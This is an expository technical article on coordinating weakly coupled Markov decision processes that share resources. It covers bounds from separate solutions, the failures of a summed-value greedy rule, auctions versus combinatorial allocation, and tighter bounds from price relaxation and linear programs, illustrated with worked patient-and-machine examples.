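# Coordinating independent Markov decision processes that share resources: single-item and combinatorial allocation

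## Separate decision problems that share resources

A weakly coupled Markov decision process models many separate decision problems that share a limited resource. For example, a hospital with more patients than treatment machines must decide each morning whom to treat. Each patient's health takes its own course, but a machine treating one patient cannot treat another, and the hospital wants the best total outcome. In *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list online advertising, surveillance and machine maintenance among the other settings with this structure. Each separate problem is often small enough to solve exactly, but following all the separate solutions at once tends to require more machines than the hospital owns, so it must also decide which patients go without.

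### One patient

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a patient is either ill or recovered. Each morning the hospital puts an ill patient on the machine or lets the patient wait. A patient on the machine recovers by the next morning with probability ¾, and one who waits stays ill. Recovery is permanent. The reward is 1 for each day the patient is recovered and 0 for each day the patient is ill.

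A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each would earn on average, shrinking a reward that lies t days ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. That sum is the value of the starting state under the policy. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ]

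R is the reward, P is the transition probability, and the sum is over possible next states s′. The quantity in the brackets is the Q-value, Q(s,a), which is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

With γ = 0.8, a recovered patient has a value of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. For an ill patient on the machine, V = 0.8 × (¾ × 5 + ¼ × V), so V = 3.75. Waiting one day and then using the machine has a Q-value of 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. Using the machine today is therefore worth 0.75 more to this patient than waiting, and that difference is a natural bid if several patients want the machine. For bigger problems, a computer starts from any guess at V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

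### Many patients at once

The formal definition of the joint problem used here comes from Singh and Cohn, in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*. Their composite MDP consists of N component MDPs with a common discount factor, put together as follows:

- A joint state lists the state of every component, so the joint state space is the product of the separate ones.
- A joint action lists one action per component, but only some combinations are feasible. The feasible set is strictly smaller than the full product.
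- The probability of a joint transition is the product of the components' transition probabilities.
- The joint reward is the sum of the components' rewards.

The components are linked only by the restriction on which combinations of actions are feasible. If every combination were feasible, the best joint policy would follow the best policy for each component separately.

This makes the composite MDP a special case of the multiagent MDP. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) described the multiagent MDP as a cooperative game whose players all share one utility function. Any agent's action in a multiagent MDP can affect any part of the state and the reward. The restless bandit is narrower than the composite MDP. Each agent has two actions, active and passive, a budget caps the number of active agents at each step, and passive agents also change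 state.

Multiplying the transition probabilities assumes that no patient's state can change another's, which fails for infectious disease. Zhang, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a second stage to each time step. Patients first change state independently, and then changes spread along the links of a contact network. Adding up rewards rules out goals that depend on a joint outcome. Raman, Shi and Fang (2024), in *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of a food-rescue platform that notifies volunteers about a trip that needs only one of them. If two volunteers would each accept with probability ½, notifying both completes the trip with probability ¾, not the 1 given by adding their probabilities. No separate rewards for each volunteer add up to the right probability for every set of volunteers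 the platform might notify.

Independence means that each agent's state evolves separately once the actions are fixed. The best action for one agent can still depend on the others, because another agent's bad luck today may tie up the machine tomorrow. An optimal policy therefore has to consider the joint state and what remains of the resource, as de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*. The other agents affect each agent only through how much of the resource they use in total.

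### Kinds of limit

The survey by de Nijs and colleagues classifies these problems partly by whether their constraints are instantaneous or budget constraints. An instantaneous constraint caps use at each step, and the resource is available again afterwards, like lanes on a road or slots on a machine. A budget constraint caps total use over the whole run, as with money or the charge in a battery, so whatever one agent uses is gone for everyone. With a budget, the coordinator has to track the remaining amount as part of the state. Some problems have both kinds of constraint, such as a factory whose machines are free again the next day but whose raw material gets used up.

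Resource limits can also be hard, meaning they hold however events turn out, or soft, meaning they hold only on average. A power grid needs a hard limit if an overload would cause a blackout, but a soft limit may be enough if a short overload only warms the equipment. Planning with soft limits is much easier and can be done in polynomial time.

Researchers often replace a hard limit with a soft one to get a problem they can solve. In *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population*, Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie (2026) model a care programme with m places, where patients stay enrolled for a random time. The feasible set changes from period to period because the hospital cannot pick someone who is already enrolled, and current plus new patients may not exceed m. The authors relax the capacity limit by requiring only that expected enrolment stay within m in each period.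 Hong and colleagues go further and require only that their per-step budgets hold on average over time. Both relaxed problems allow everything the original did, so their optimal values are upper bounds on what any policy can achieve under the hard limit. However, a solution to the relaxed enrolment problem may enrol more than m patients, so a hospital with exactly m places may not be able to use it.

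### Why nobody solves the joint problem directly

In principle the Bellman equation for the composite MDP settles everything. In practice the joint state space is hopeless. Hosseini, Hoey and Cohen (2013), in *A Coordinated MDP Approach to Multi-Agent Planning for Resource Allocation*, simulated patients who need several pieces of equipment in a set order. Health has three levels, and each piece of equipment is, for each patient, still needed, in use or finished with. With four pieces of equipment a single patient has 3 × 3⁴ = 243 states. Their formulas for the joint problem give these counts:

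| Patients | Joint states | Ways to give four items to different patients | States if solved separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 billion | 24 | 972 |
| 6 | 206 trillion | 360 | 1,458 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10²³ | 5,040 | 2,430 |

The number of joint actions grows too, but here the main obstacle is the number of states. Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues met the same obstacle in *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (1998), where the task was to assign weapons to targets in military planning. Exact solution took about 10 minutes for 5 targets and 50 weapons, and up to 6 hours for 6 targets and 60 weapons. Larger problems were out of reach. Computers are far faster now, but if each extra target multiplies the time by 36, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about two more targets. A general shortcut is also unlikely, because finding an optimal policy for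 restless bandits is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-hard problem.

### What a coordinator does instead

The usual approach is to solve each agent's MDP alone and have a central coordinator combine the results into a feasible joint action at each step. Two values help assess how well this can perform. The disjoint value is the sum of the agents' optimal values when each MDP is solved alone, ignoring the shared limit. The coupled value is the optimal value of the composite MDP with the limit enforced. The disjoint value is at least as large as the coupled value, because removing a limit cannot make the best policy worse.

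Suppose two of the ill patients from before share one machine. Their disjoint value is 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.5. If the hospital treats one of them, that patient recovers with probability ¾, and the pair is worth 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 the next morning. With probability ¼ both are still ill, and the pair is worth its coupled value W again. So W = 0.8 × (¾ × 8.75 + ¼ × W), which gives W ≈ 6.56.

The simplest coordinator follows the summed-value rule, which at each step picks the feasible joint action with the largest sum of separately computed Q-values. Here that sum is 3.75 for the treated patient plus 3 for the waiting one, or 6.75. This is too high because the Q-value of waiting assumes the machine will be free tomorrow, and there is a one-in-four chance it won't be. The error is harmless here because the patients are identical, so either can go first.

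When there are several items to hand out, coordinators differ in how much they consider at once. In single-item coordination each item goes out on bids for that item alone. The auction of Hosseini and colleagues works this way. Every patient bids on the item that would benefit them most, the highest bidder gets it, and the losers move on to their next choice. They give an example in which four patients all want four items in the same order:

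| Patient | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Patient A outbids everyone for item 4, D takes item 3, C takes item 2, and B is left with item 1, for a total of 10 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 22. The best total is 25, with A on item 1, C on item 2, B on item 3 and D on item 4. A, C and D lose only one point for each step down the list, while B loses three points between items 3 and 2. B should therefore get item 3, but the auction gives it to D because B never has the highest bid.

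Matching gets the 25. It chooses all agent-item pairs at once, with at most one item per agent, and computers do this quickly even for large tables. It cannot represent an agent whose items affect each other's value. *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot that bids the travel cost of visiting target locations. It initially bids 3 for one target. Once it has won a neighbouring target, the extra cost of visiting the original target falls to 1, while that of a target on the opposite side rises from 2 to 4. Auctioning the targets in sequence, with new bids after each sale, accounts for some of these effects, but it still allocates the first target without considering them.

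In bundle bidding, each agent bids on whole sets of items, and the coordinator picks the best combination of bids. Dolgov and Durfee's *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* defines a bundle's value to an agent with an MDP as the value of the best policy that those resources make possible. Bundle bidding takes a lot of computation. Ten items make 1,023 bundles and thirty make over a billion, computing each bid can be a hard problem, and picking the winners is also hard. Matching and bundle bidding both count as combinatorial allocation, since both choose the whole allocation at once.

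### Three ways to lose value

A coordinator that combines separate solutions to the decision problems can achieve less value than solving them jointly would. It may overestimate future access to the resource, allocate items one at a time, or use bids that omit the value of bundles.

Overestimated access is the least visible of these. Suppose one machine serves one patient a day. Patients A and B would each gain 10 if treated today, 9 if treated tomorrow and nothing if treated later. Patient C would gain 2 if treated today and nothing later. Under the summed-value rule, treating A today scores 10 + 9 + 0 = 19, and so does treating B. Treating C scores 2 + 9 + 9 = 20, so C gets the machine. But the machine can treat only one of A and B tomorrow, so the actual total is 2 + 9 = 11. Treating A today and B tomorrow would have given 19.

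A better auction of today's slot would not have helped, since there was only one item to sell. The coordinator could also allocate tomorrow's slot today, which works in this example. But when recovery is uncertain, this commits the slot before anyone knows who will still need it, a weakness of advance allocation that de Nijs and colleagues identify. Meuleau and colleagues met a version of the same loss in their own method, which planned each target's weapons as if enough aircraft would always be available. They warned that applying the aircraft limit only at the moment of action could leave the value estimate far too high.

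Choosing item by item lost three points in the auction above, and matching recovers them. Matching does not help with missing bundle values, because it gives each agent at most one item. For example, a patient who can be treated only with both a scanner and a technician gains nothing from either one alone, so honest single-item bids are zero and the patient never gets treated. Allowing a bid on the pair solves this problem. Combinatorial allocation can therefore repair the losses from item-by-item choice and from missing bundle values, but it does not correct overestimates of future access.

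A proof can bound these losses for every problem that meets its assumptions, and a small example solved exactly can show that a loss occurs. Simulations measure how large the losses are in a chosen model. Only a test in a live service can show whether a coordinator helps when people's states and rewards do not quite fit the model.

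## How far the sum of separate optima can be from the joint optimum

Once each agent's MDP has been solved alone, two numbers are available at no extra cost: the largest of the separate optimal values and their sum. Singh and Cohn proved that the coupled value lies between them. Writing Vᵢ(sᵢ) for agent i's separate optimal value and V(s) for the coupled value in joint state s:

max over i of Vᵢ(sᵢ) ≤ V(s) ≤ V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … + V_N(s_N)

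### Why the bounds hold

Under any joint policy that respects the shared limit, agent i's expected reward is at most Vᵢ(sᵢ). The policy may use the other agents' states to choose agent i's action, but once that action is fixed, those states don't affect where agent i goes next. Using them is therefore no better for agent i than randomizing its action, which cannot raise its expected reward above Vᵢ(sᵢ). Summing over the agents gives the upper bound Σᵢ Vᵢ(sᵢ) on the joint optimum.

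If no reward is negative, the joint optimum is at least the largest separate value. The agent with that value can follow its own optimal policy while the other agents take any actions that the limit allows alongside its own. It then collects its full separate value, and the other agents' rewards cannot reduce the total.

Singh and Cohn assume non-negative rewards throughout, and the lower bound can fail without that assumption. Suppose each of two agents receives a reward of −5 if it is not served and 0 if it is, and a single server can serve only one of them. Each agent would be served if it were alone, so both separate values are 0, and their maximum is 0. When the agents share the server, one goes unserved, so the coupled value is −5, which violates the lower bound. The upper bound still holds because −5 is less than the sum of the separate values, which is 0.

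Shifting the rewards fixes this. If we add 5 to both agents' rewards, each earns 5 with service and 0 without. The bounds become 5 and 10, and subtracting the added 10 gives −5 and 0, which contain the true value. In general, if no reward is below −c, the coupled value is at least the largest separate value minus (N − 1)c/(1 − γ). This bound is often of little use. With ten agents, penalties of up to 5 and γ = 0.9, the deduction is 450.

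The lower bound also holds only if the other agents have actions that fit the leader's choice. Suppose patient B is halfway through a treatment on the machine that can't be interrupted, and finishing it is worth 1. Patient A would gain 10 from the machine today and nothing later. A's separate value is 10, but no feasible joint action puts A on the machine today, so the coupled value is 1. Singh and Cohn assume in their proof that the others can always be fitted around the leader, which in practice means that every agent must be able to wait.

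Both proofs allow the agents' transitions to be correlated, provided each agent's own transition probabilities depend only on its own state and action. The bounds therefore still hold when a single random event changes the states of two agents at once.

### Both ends can be reached

If A needs the machine only on Monday and B only on Tuesday, the limit never binds and the coupled value equals the sum of the separate values. At the other extreme, suppose N identical agents each gain 1 from using the machine today and nothing later. Each has a separate value of 1, so the sum is N, but only one agent can use the machine today, so the coupled value is 1.

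Both constructions work for any list of non-negative separate values, because they differ only in whether the agents need the server at the same moment or at different ones. No formula that uses only the separate values can therefore give a narrower range. The disjoint value is at most N times the coupled value, because the largest of N numbers is at least their average, and it can reach that limit. For the two ill patients who share a machine, the bounds are 3.75 and 7.5 and the true value is 6.56. Narrowing the range requires taking some account of when the agents compete, which charging a price for the resource does.

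### The summed-value rule

The bounds describe the best joint policy. The summed-value rule is one particular policy, and it can do much worse. In joint state s it picks the feasible joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) with the largest sum of separate Q-values:

Q₁(s₁,a₁) + Q₂(s₂,a₂) + … + Q_N(s_N,a_N)

Singh and Cohn call this the naive greedy policy. Because rewards add across the MDPs and expectation is linear, the policy is equivalent to looking one step ahead in the composite MDP and using the disjoint value for everything after that. It uses the correct current rewards, transition probabilities and resource limit, so its only error is in its estimate of future value.

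When one server takes one agent per step, the rule is simpler. The total for each choice is the total if everyone waits plus the chosen agent's gain from being served now instead of waiting, so the server goes to the agent with the largest gain.

A starker version of the earlier three-patient example has two steps, one service per step and no discounting. Jobs A and B are each worth 10 at either step. Job C is worth 1, and only at step one.

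| Job served at step one | Score under the rule | Best total that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 | 20 |
| C | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 | 11 |

In A's separate solution, the server is free at step two, so A gains nothing from going now. The same is true of B, so the rule serves C. Only one of A and B then fits into step two, and the rule ends with 11. The optimum is 20, the largest separate value is 10, and the sum of the separate values is 21.

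With a discount factor γ, serving C scores 1 + 20γ and serving A scores 10 + 10γ, so the rule wrongly chooses C only when γ is above 0.9. Serving A is actually better by 9 at every γ.

The example extends to T steps, with T lasting jobs worth 1 each and, at each of the first T − 1 steps, a new tiny job worth 0.01 that expires if not served then. Before the last step, serving a lasting job now rather than later gains nothing, while serving a tiny job gains 0.01, so the rule serves tiny jobs until the last step and then one lasting job. With T = 10 it earns 1.09, and the optimum is 10. As the tiny jobs' value approaches zero, the rule's share of the optimum falls toward 1/T, which shrinks as T grows. Serving the most valuable job at each step, with no regard for the future, would earn the optimum, T.

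As with the three patients, a better auction or matching would not help, because the rule, unlike item-by-item choice, already finds the best feasible joint action according to its scores.

The conflict also appears too late to avoid. At step one, the best feasible score is 21, equal to the disjoint value, because serving C while A and B wait is optimal for each job taken alone. The separate policies first conflict at step two, after the first slot has been used on C, when A and B together have a disjoint value of 20 but the server can deliver only 10.

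### Equal overestimates do no harm

The disjoint value is never lower than the coupled value, but an overestimate alone is not enough to cause a bad decision. If the disjoint value exceeded the coupled value by the same amount, k, in every joint state, every action's score would be too high by γk. The ranking of actions would not change, so the rule would be optimal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) makes the same point about learned values in general, noting that uniform overestimates may not harm the policy, while uneven ones spread wrong information about which states are better than others.

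In the example, serving C leads to a state where A and B are both waiting for one slot, and the disjoint value there is 10 too high. Serving A leads to a state where only B is waiting, and the disjoint value there is exact. The overestimate of 10 is larger than the true advantage of serving A, which is 9, so the rule serves C. In general, the rule prefers a worse action only if that action's discounted expected overestimate exceeds the better action's by at least the true difference in value.

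The overestimates tend to be largest when many agents are waiting for the same future slots. The rule therefore tends to choose actions that leave many agents waiting, and it repeatedly postpones work that could be done at any time.

In some problems, the summed-value rule postpones every task forever. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a single robot with several tasks, each solved as its own MDP. This has the structure of a composite MDP in which all tasks must accept the same move. In one example, the robot has a fruit worth 1 two moves away in each of three directions and a wall in the fourth. With γ = 0.9, walking into the wall has a summed value of 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, because each fruit's value is computed as if the robot will head for that fruit next. Moving towards one fruit has a summed value of only 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.36, because it takes the robot further from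 the other two. The robot therefore walks into the wall forever and earns nothing. Going for a single fruit would earn 0.9, so the summed-value rule can fall below even the lower bound on the coupled value.

The paper calls such states attractors and found them in a small version of Pac-Man with a separate learner for each possible fruit location. With γ = 0.9, the player went to the middle of the grid and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost optimally. Attractors cannot occur if no action is ever worse for any task than losing a turn, and the paper gives resource scheduling as an example where this holds. This condition guarantees progress but not optimality. In the A, B, C example the server is never idle, and the rule still loses 9 of 20.

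### Values that allow for the other agents

The source of the error is a single step in the calculation. Each agent's separate solution takes the maximum over its own next actions, and the rule adds up these maxima, although one feasible joint action may not achieve them all. An alternative is to value each agent's future under the actions the coordinator will actually choose:

Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) = average of [ reward to agent i + γ Qᵢ(s′, the action the coordinator picks for i in s′) ]

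Suppose the coordinator serves A at step two if A is still waiting, and B otherwise. Serving C first now scores 1 + 10 + 0 = 11 and serving A first scores 10 + 10 + 0 = 20, so the rule chooses correctly.

B's value now depends on whether A is still waiting, so each agent's Q-values have to cover the joint state, which solving the agents separately was meant to avoid. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* proves that this method reaches the joint optimum if every learner sees the full state, but gives no guarantee if learners see only their own part. In the Pac-Man test, learners with partial views still came close to the optimum, though they had trouble collecting the last fruits. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a related idea for safety constraints. They estimate how well a team will meet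 a constraint under the policy that pursues the team's main goal, because an estimate that took its own maximum would be too optimistic.

A sum of separate values also cannot always represent the joint value exactly. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, proved that the value of a fixed joint policy splits exactly into one term per agent for every choice of rewards if and only if the joint transition matrix is a weighted combination of matrices in which the agents move independently.

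The two ill patients show both cases. If a coin toss each morning decides who gets the machine, even when the winner has already recovered, the matrix is an equal mixture of "A on the machine, B waiting" and the reverse. Each ill patient then has value 3, and the pair has value exactly 6. Giving the machine to whoever is still ill is better, with value 6.56 when both are ill, 8.75 when one is and 10 when neither is. These are not sums of separate values, because 6.56 + 10 would then equal 8.75 + 8.75. This policy makes A's access depend on B's health, and no pair of separate value functions can reproduce its values, however they are learned.

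### How much the rule can lose

A general theorem limits the damage from acting on approximate values. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered a policy that looks one step ahead using an estimate of the optimal value that is off by less than ε in every state. They showed that its value falls short of the optimum by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

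The proof considers the state with the largest shortfall, L. Let a be an optimal action there and b the action the policy picks. Under the estimated values, b looks at least as good as a. Replacing the estimates with true values changes each side by at most γε, so b is worse than a by at most 2γε. From the next state on, the shortfall is again at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the inequality with the same constant when a measure of risk replaces the average over next states.

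The bound can be halved for the summed-value rule. The disjoint value never underestimates the joint optimum, so suppose the overestimate is at most ε. Subtracting ε/2 from every estimate does not change the rule's choices, and it puts every error between −ε/2 and ε/2. The loss is therefore at most γε/(1 − γ).

The bound can be close to the actual loss or far above it, and the formula alone is not enough to determine which. For the two patients, the disjoint value is 0.94 too high when both are ill and exact otherwise. With γ = 0.8, the bound on the loss is 3.75 out of 6.56, but the actual loss is zero. For the A, B, C example, with one future step and no discounting, the same argument gives a bound of 10, and the actual loss is 9.

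The bound gets looser as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.95 the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is 19, so to guarantee a loss of at most 10%, the disjoint value must be within about half a percent of the coupled value in every joint state. That is plausible if the resource limit rarely binds. If agents compete regularly, the bound will often exceed the total value at stake and so guarantee nothing.

Using the bound also requires knowing ε, which depends on the unknown coupled value. Singh and Yee give an upper limit on ε that can be computed: the largest change that one application of the Bellman equation makes to the estimate, divided by 1 − γ. For the summed-value rule, the change in a joint state is the disjoint value minus the best feasible sum of Q-values. When both patients are ill, it is 7.5 − 6.75 = 0.75, so ε is at most 3.75 and the loss at most 15, which is more than the whole problem's value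 of 6.56.

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) remark that the general bound is probably loose. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand) explains why agents often perform close to the optimum even when their value estimates are far off. If the best action usually beats the next best by a clear margin, moderate errors seldom change the choice, and the loss shrinks more than proportionally as the error shrinks. This helps the summed-value rule when one agent's need is plainly the most urgent, but not in the A, B, C example, where the margin is large but the overestimates differ by even more.

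### Using both bounds to find the optimum

Singh and Cohn did not stop at the rule. Their merging algorithm uses the two bounds to find the optimal joint policy with less work than solving the composite MDP from scratch. It works as follows:

- When a joint state first comes up, its lower bound is the largest separate value and its upper bound is the sum.
- Each update applies the composite Bellman equation to both bounds, using only feasible joint actions, which brings the bounds closer together.
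- If the upper bound on one action's value is below the lower bound on another's, the first action cannot be optimal, and the algorithm drops it for good.
- Only states that can still be reached from the starting state through the remaining actions get updated.

The algorithm stops when each state has one action left, or when the remaining ones are within a chosen tolerance of each other.

In the A, B, C example, serving A first is worth exactly 20, because only B is left afterwards. Serving C first leaves A and B waiting with one slot. The initial bounds on that state are 10 and 20, so serving C is worth between 11 and 21. Since 21 is more than 20, the algorithm keeps C for now. One update of the state with A and B waiting shows that the server can collect only 10 there, which the summed-value rule does not take into account. Serving C is then worth exactly 11, and the algorithm drops it.

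If a decision is due before the algorithm has finished, Singh and Cohn take the action with the highest lower bound. Under the conditions for the lower bound, this always earns at least the leader's separate value, because at every step it does at least as well as following the leader would. The summed-value rule has no such guarantee, as the robot at the wall shows. But the lower bound counts only one agent's future, so acting on it can lose reward that the summed-value rule would collect. Suppose there are three steps, two lasting jobs worth 7 each, and a job worth 6 that expires after step one. There is time to do all three and earn 20. The lower bound is 7 + 7 = 14 for starting with a lasting job and 6 + 7 = 13 for starting with the urgent one, so the urgent job is lost. The summed-value rule starts with the urgent job and earns the full 20.

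Singh and Cohn tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent has to avoid a predator and find food. Each step away from the predator earns 0.5 and each piece of food earns 1. The predator always heads straight for the agent at half the agent's speed, and the agent makes a random move 10% of the time. Each task has 625 states (25 positions for the agent times 25 for the predator or the food). The joint problem has 15,625 states rather than 625 × 625 because the two tasks share the agent's position. A random move also affects both tasks at once. The test therefore departs slightly from the definition of a composite MDP, but the bounds still hold.

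Value iteration solved each task alone in fewer than 5,000 state updates, but solving the joint problem directly took about a million. The merging algorithm started from the two separate solutions and reached the same optimal performance with a quarter to a fifth as many updates as the direct method. Both methods updated only the states they encountered, so the saving came from the bounds and the pruning. The summed-value rule needed no further updates but performed well below the optimum.

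The fivefold saving is for one small problem with two tasks, and it does not change how the number of joint states grows. The pruning may also become less effective as agents are added, because the sum of the separate optima can be up to N times their maximum for N agents, and wide bounds rule out few actions.

Later work uses such bounds to guide learning when the joint problem is too big to solve exactly. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives them from solved component tasks and clips a learner's estimates to stay within them. El Shar and Jiang (2023), in *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks*, do this for composite MDPs, using an upper bound obtained by penalizing use of the shared resource. In simulations with up to 10 agents and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions, their method learned faster than an ordinary deep Q-network, which estimates the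 joint Q-values with a neural network and does not use the separate problems.

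## Tighter bounds from pricing or dividing the shared resource

The largest separate value (the lower bound) and the sum of the separate values (the upper bound) can be far apart because neither accounts for when the agents compete. Charging agents for the resource lowers the upper bound, and dividing the resource among them in advance can raise the lower bound. In both cases, each agent's MDP can still be solved separately.

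### Charging for the resource

Suppose b units of the resource are available at each step, and agent i uses dᵢ(s,a) units when it takes action a in state s. The price relaxation (also called Lagrangian relaxation) drops the limit and charges λ per unit instead. The bound comes from four steps:

1. Subtract the charge λdᵢ(s,a) from agent i's reward.
2. Solve each agent's MDP alone with the reduced rewards: Hᵢ(s) = max over a of [ Rᵢ(s,a) − λdᵢ(s,a) + γ Σ Pᵢ(s′ | s,a) Hᵢ(s′) ].
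3. Add back the price of the whole capacity. This is λb per step, or λb/(1 − γ) over an endless discounted run, so the bound is B(λ) = λb/(1 − γ) + H₁(s₁) + … + H_N(s_N).
4. Repeat with other prices λ ≥ 0 and keep the lowest B(λ).

Any joint policy that respects the limit uses at most b units, so adding λ to its total for every unused unit cannot lower that total. The new total equals the price of the whole capacity plus the sum of the agents' rewards after charges. No joint policy can earn agent i more than Hᵢ after charges, for the same reason that none can earn it more than its separate optimum without charges. The coupled value is therefore at most B(λ) at every price.

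At a price of zero there are no charges, so B(0) is the disjoint value, the sum of the separate optima. The bound at the best price is therefore never worse than this sum.

The best price is easy to find. If the agents' policies are fixed, B is linear in the price, with a slope equal to total capacity minus the agents' total expected use. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (Ye, Zhu and Zhou, 2014) explains that B(λ) is the highest of these lines, so it is convex and piecewise linear. Raising the price lowers the bound if expected use exceeds capacity, and lowering the price does so if expected use is below capacity. With several resources, each has its own price.

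### The A, B, C example with a price

In the A, B, C example, one server works for two steps, jobs A and B are worth 10 each at either step, and job C is worth 1 at step one only. If each service costs λ at both steps, A and B are each worth max(10 − λ, 0) and C is worth max(1 − λ, 0). The bound is the sum of the three jobs' values plus 2λ for the two slots.

A coordinator can also use priced values when it looks one step ahead. Each job's score is its immediate reward, plus λ for the remaining slot, plus the priced values of the jobs still waiting. Serving A first gives 10 + λ + (10 − λ) = 20. Serving C first gives 1 + λ + 2(10 − λ) = 21 − λ.

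| Price per service | Upper bound | Score for serving A first | Score for serving C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Any price from 1 to 10 gives a bound of exactly 20, the true optimum. At any of these prices above 1, the coordinator correctly serves A or B first. At a price of 1, the scores tie, so the coordinator might still serve C and end up with 11. Prices that give equally tight bounds can therefore lead to different decisions.

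Hawkins (2003), in *A Langrangian decomposition approach to weakly coupled dynamic optimization problems*, similarly built policies for the whole problem. Hawkins solved small dynamic programs to get the bounds, then used integer programming to combine their solutions into feasible policies. Applied to restless bandits, queueing networks, supply chains and online auctions, these policies reportedly appeared near optimal. The Whittle index uses the same charge, ranking each agent by the charge at which serving it and not serving it are equally good.

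### One price for all time, or one for each day

A single price limits only total discounted use over the whole run, which can be much too weak a constraint. In the example of two ill patients who share one machine, with γ = 0.8, each patient wants the machine every day until recovery. This comes to 1.25 discounted days each, or 2.5 for the pair, while the machine offers 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. Because total demand is below total capacity, charging for the machine only loosens the bound, with B(λ) = 7.5 + 2.5λ for small λ. The best single price is therefore zero, and the bound stays at the disjoint value of 7.5.

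The patients compete for the machine on the first day or two, so its price should be high then and fall afterwards. Suppose the machine costs 1.20 today, 0.75 tomorrow and nothing after that. From the third day on, an ill patient is worth 3.75 as before. Using the machine is worth 3.75 − 0.75 = 3 tomorrow and 0.8 × (¾ × 5 + ¼ × 3) − 1.20 = 2.40 today, the same as waiting in both cases. The two patients are together worth 4.80, and the machine's price adds 1.20 for today and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for tomorrow. The bound is therefore 6.60, compared with a coupled value of 6.56.

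For this reason, Adelman and colleagues use a separate price for each period in their model of a care programme. This gives a tighter bound than a single price, but there are more prices to search over.

### The same bound as a linear program

The best price can also be found without a search, by solving one linear program. Its unknowns are frequencies: xᵢ(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that agent i takes action a in state s. The program chooses non-negative frequencies that maximize the total reward Σ Rᵢ(s,a) xᵢ(s,a), subject to two conditions:

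- Each agent's frequencies must be possible. For every state s′, Σ over a of xᵢ(s′,a) equals the probability of starting in s′ plus γ Σ Pᵢ(s′ | s,a) xᵢ(s,a).
- Total expected use must fit the total capacity: Σ dᵢ(s,a) xᵢ(s,a) ≤ b/(1 − γ), summed over all agents, states and actions.

Only the second condition connects the agents, because the first involves one agent at a time. The best price is the second condition's dual variable, which is the amount by which the optimum would rise with one more unit of total capacity. *Multi-gear bandits, partial conservation laws, and indexability* (2026) uses this duality to show that, for projects that can run at several speeds, a best price exists and the bound it gives equals the optimum of the relaxed problem.

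The program is much smaller than the joint problem. For ten patients in the hospital simulation by Hosseini and colleagues, it has 10 × 243 × 5 = 12,150 unknowns (patients × states × actions), while the joint problem has about 7 × 10²³ states. Hong and colleagues use a version for long-run average reward, in which each unknown is the fraction of time an agent spends in a given state taking a given action. Because their agents are identical, the program needs unknowns for only one agent, however many there are.

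The linear program also shows how the price relaxation weakens the shared limit. The limit becomes a single constraint on expected use, so a solution may use too much of the resource in some circumstances if it uses little enough in others.

### A tighter bound that costs more

The price bound has a well-known rival. Adelman and Mersereau (2008), in *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, compared it with a bound from a different linear program. Any function V is an upper bound on the coupled value if it satisfies

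V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

in every joint state s and for every feasible joint action a. Their program looks for the lowest such function that is a sum of one term per agent.

The priced values also satisfy these inequalities once each agent is given a share of the capacity's price, because a feasible action uses at most b units and its charge is therefore at most that price. This makes the priced values a feasible solution of the linear program, so the program's bound at the start is at least as good as theirs.

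The tighter bound takes more computation because it needs an inequality for every joint state and feasible joint action, and the number of these inequalities grows exponentially with the number of agents. The price relaxation needs only one for each agent, state and action. In practice, a solver starts with a few of the joint inequalities and adds violated ones as it finds them. Finding a violated inequality requires solving an integer program, and Zhang (2022) notes in *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals* that this problem is NP-hard in general.

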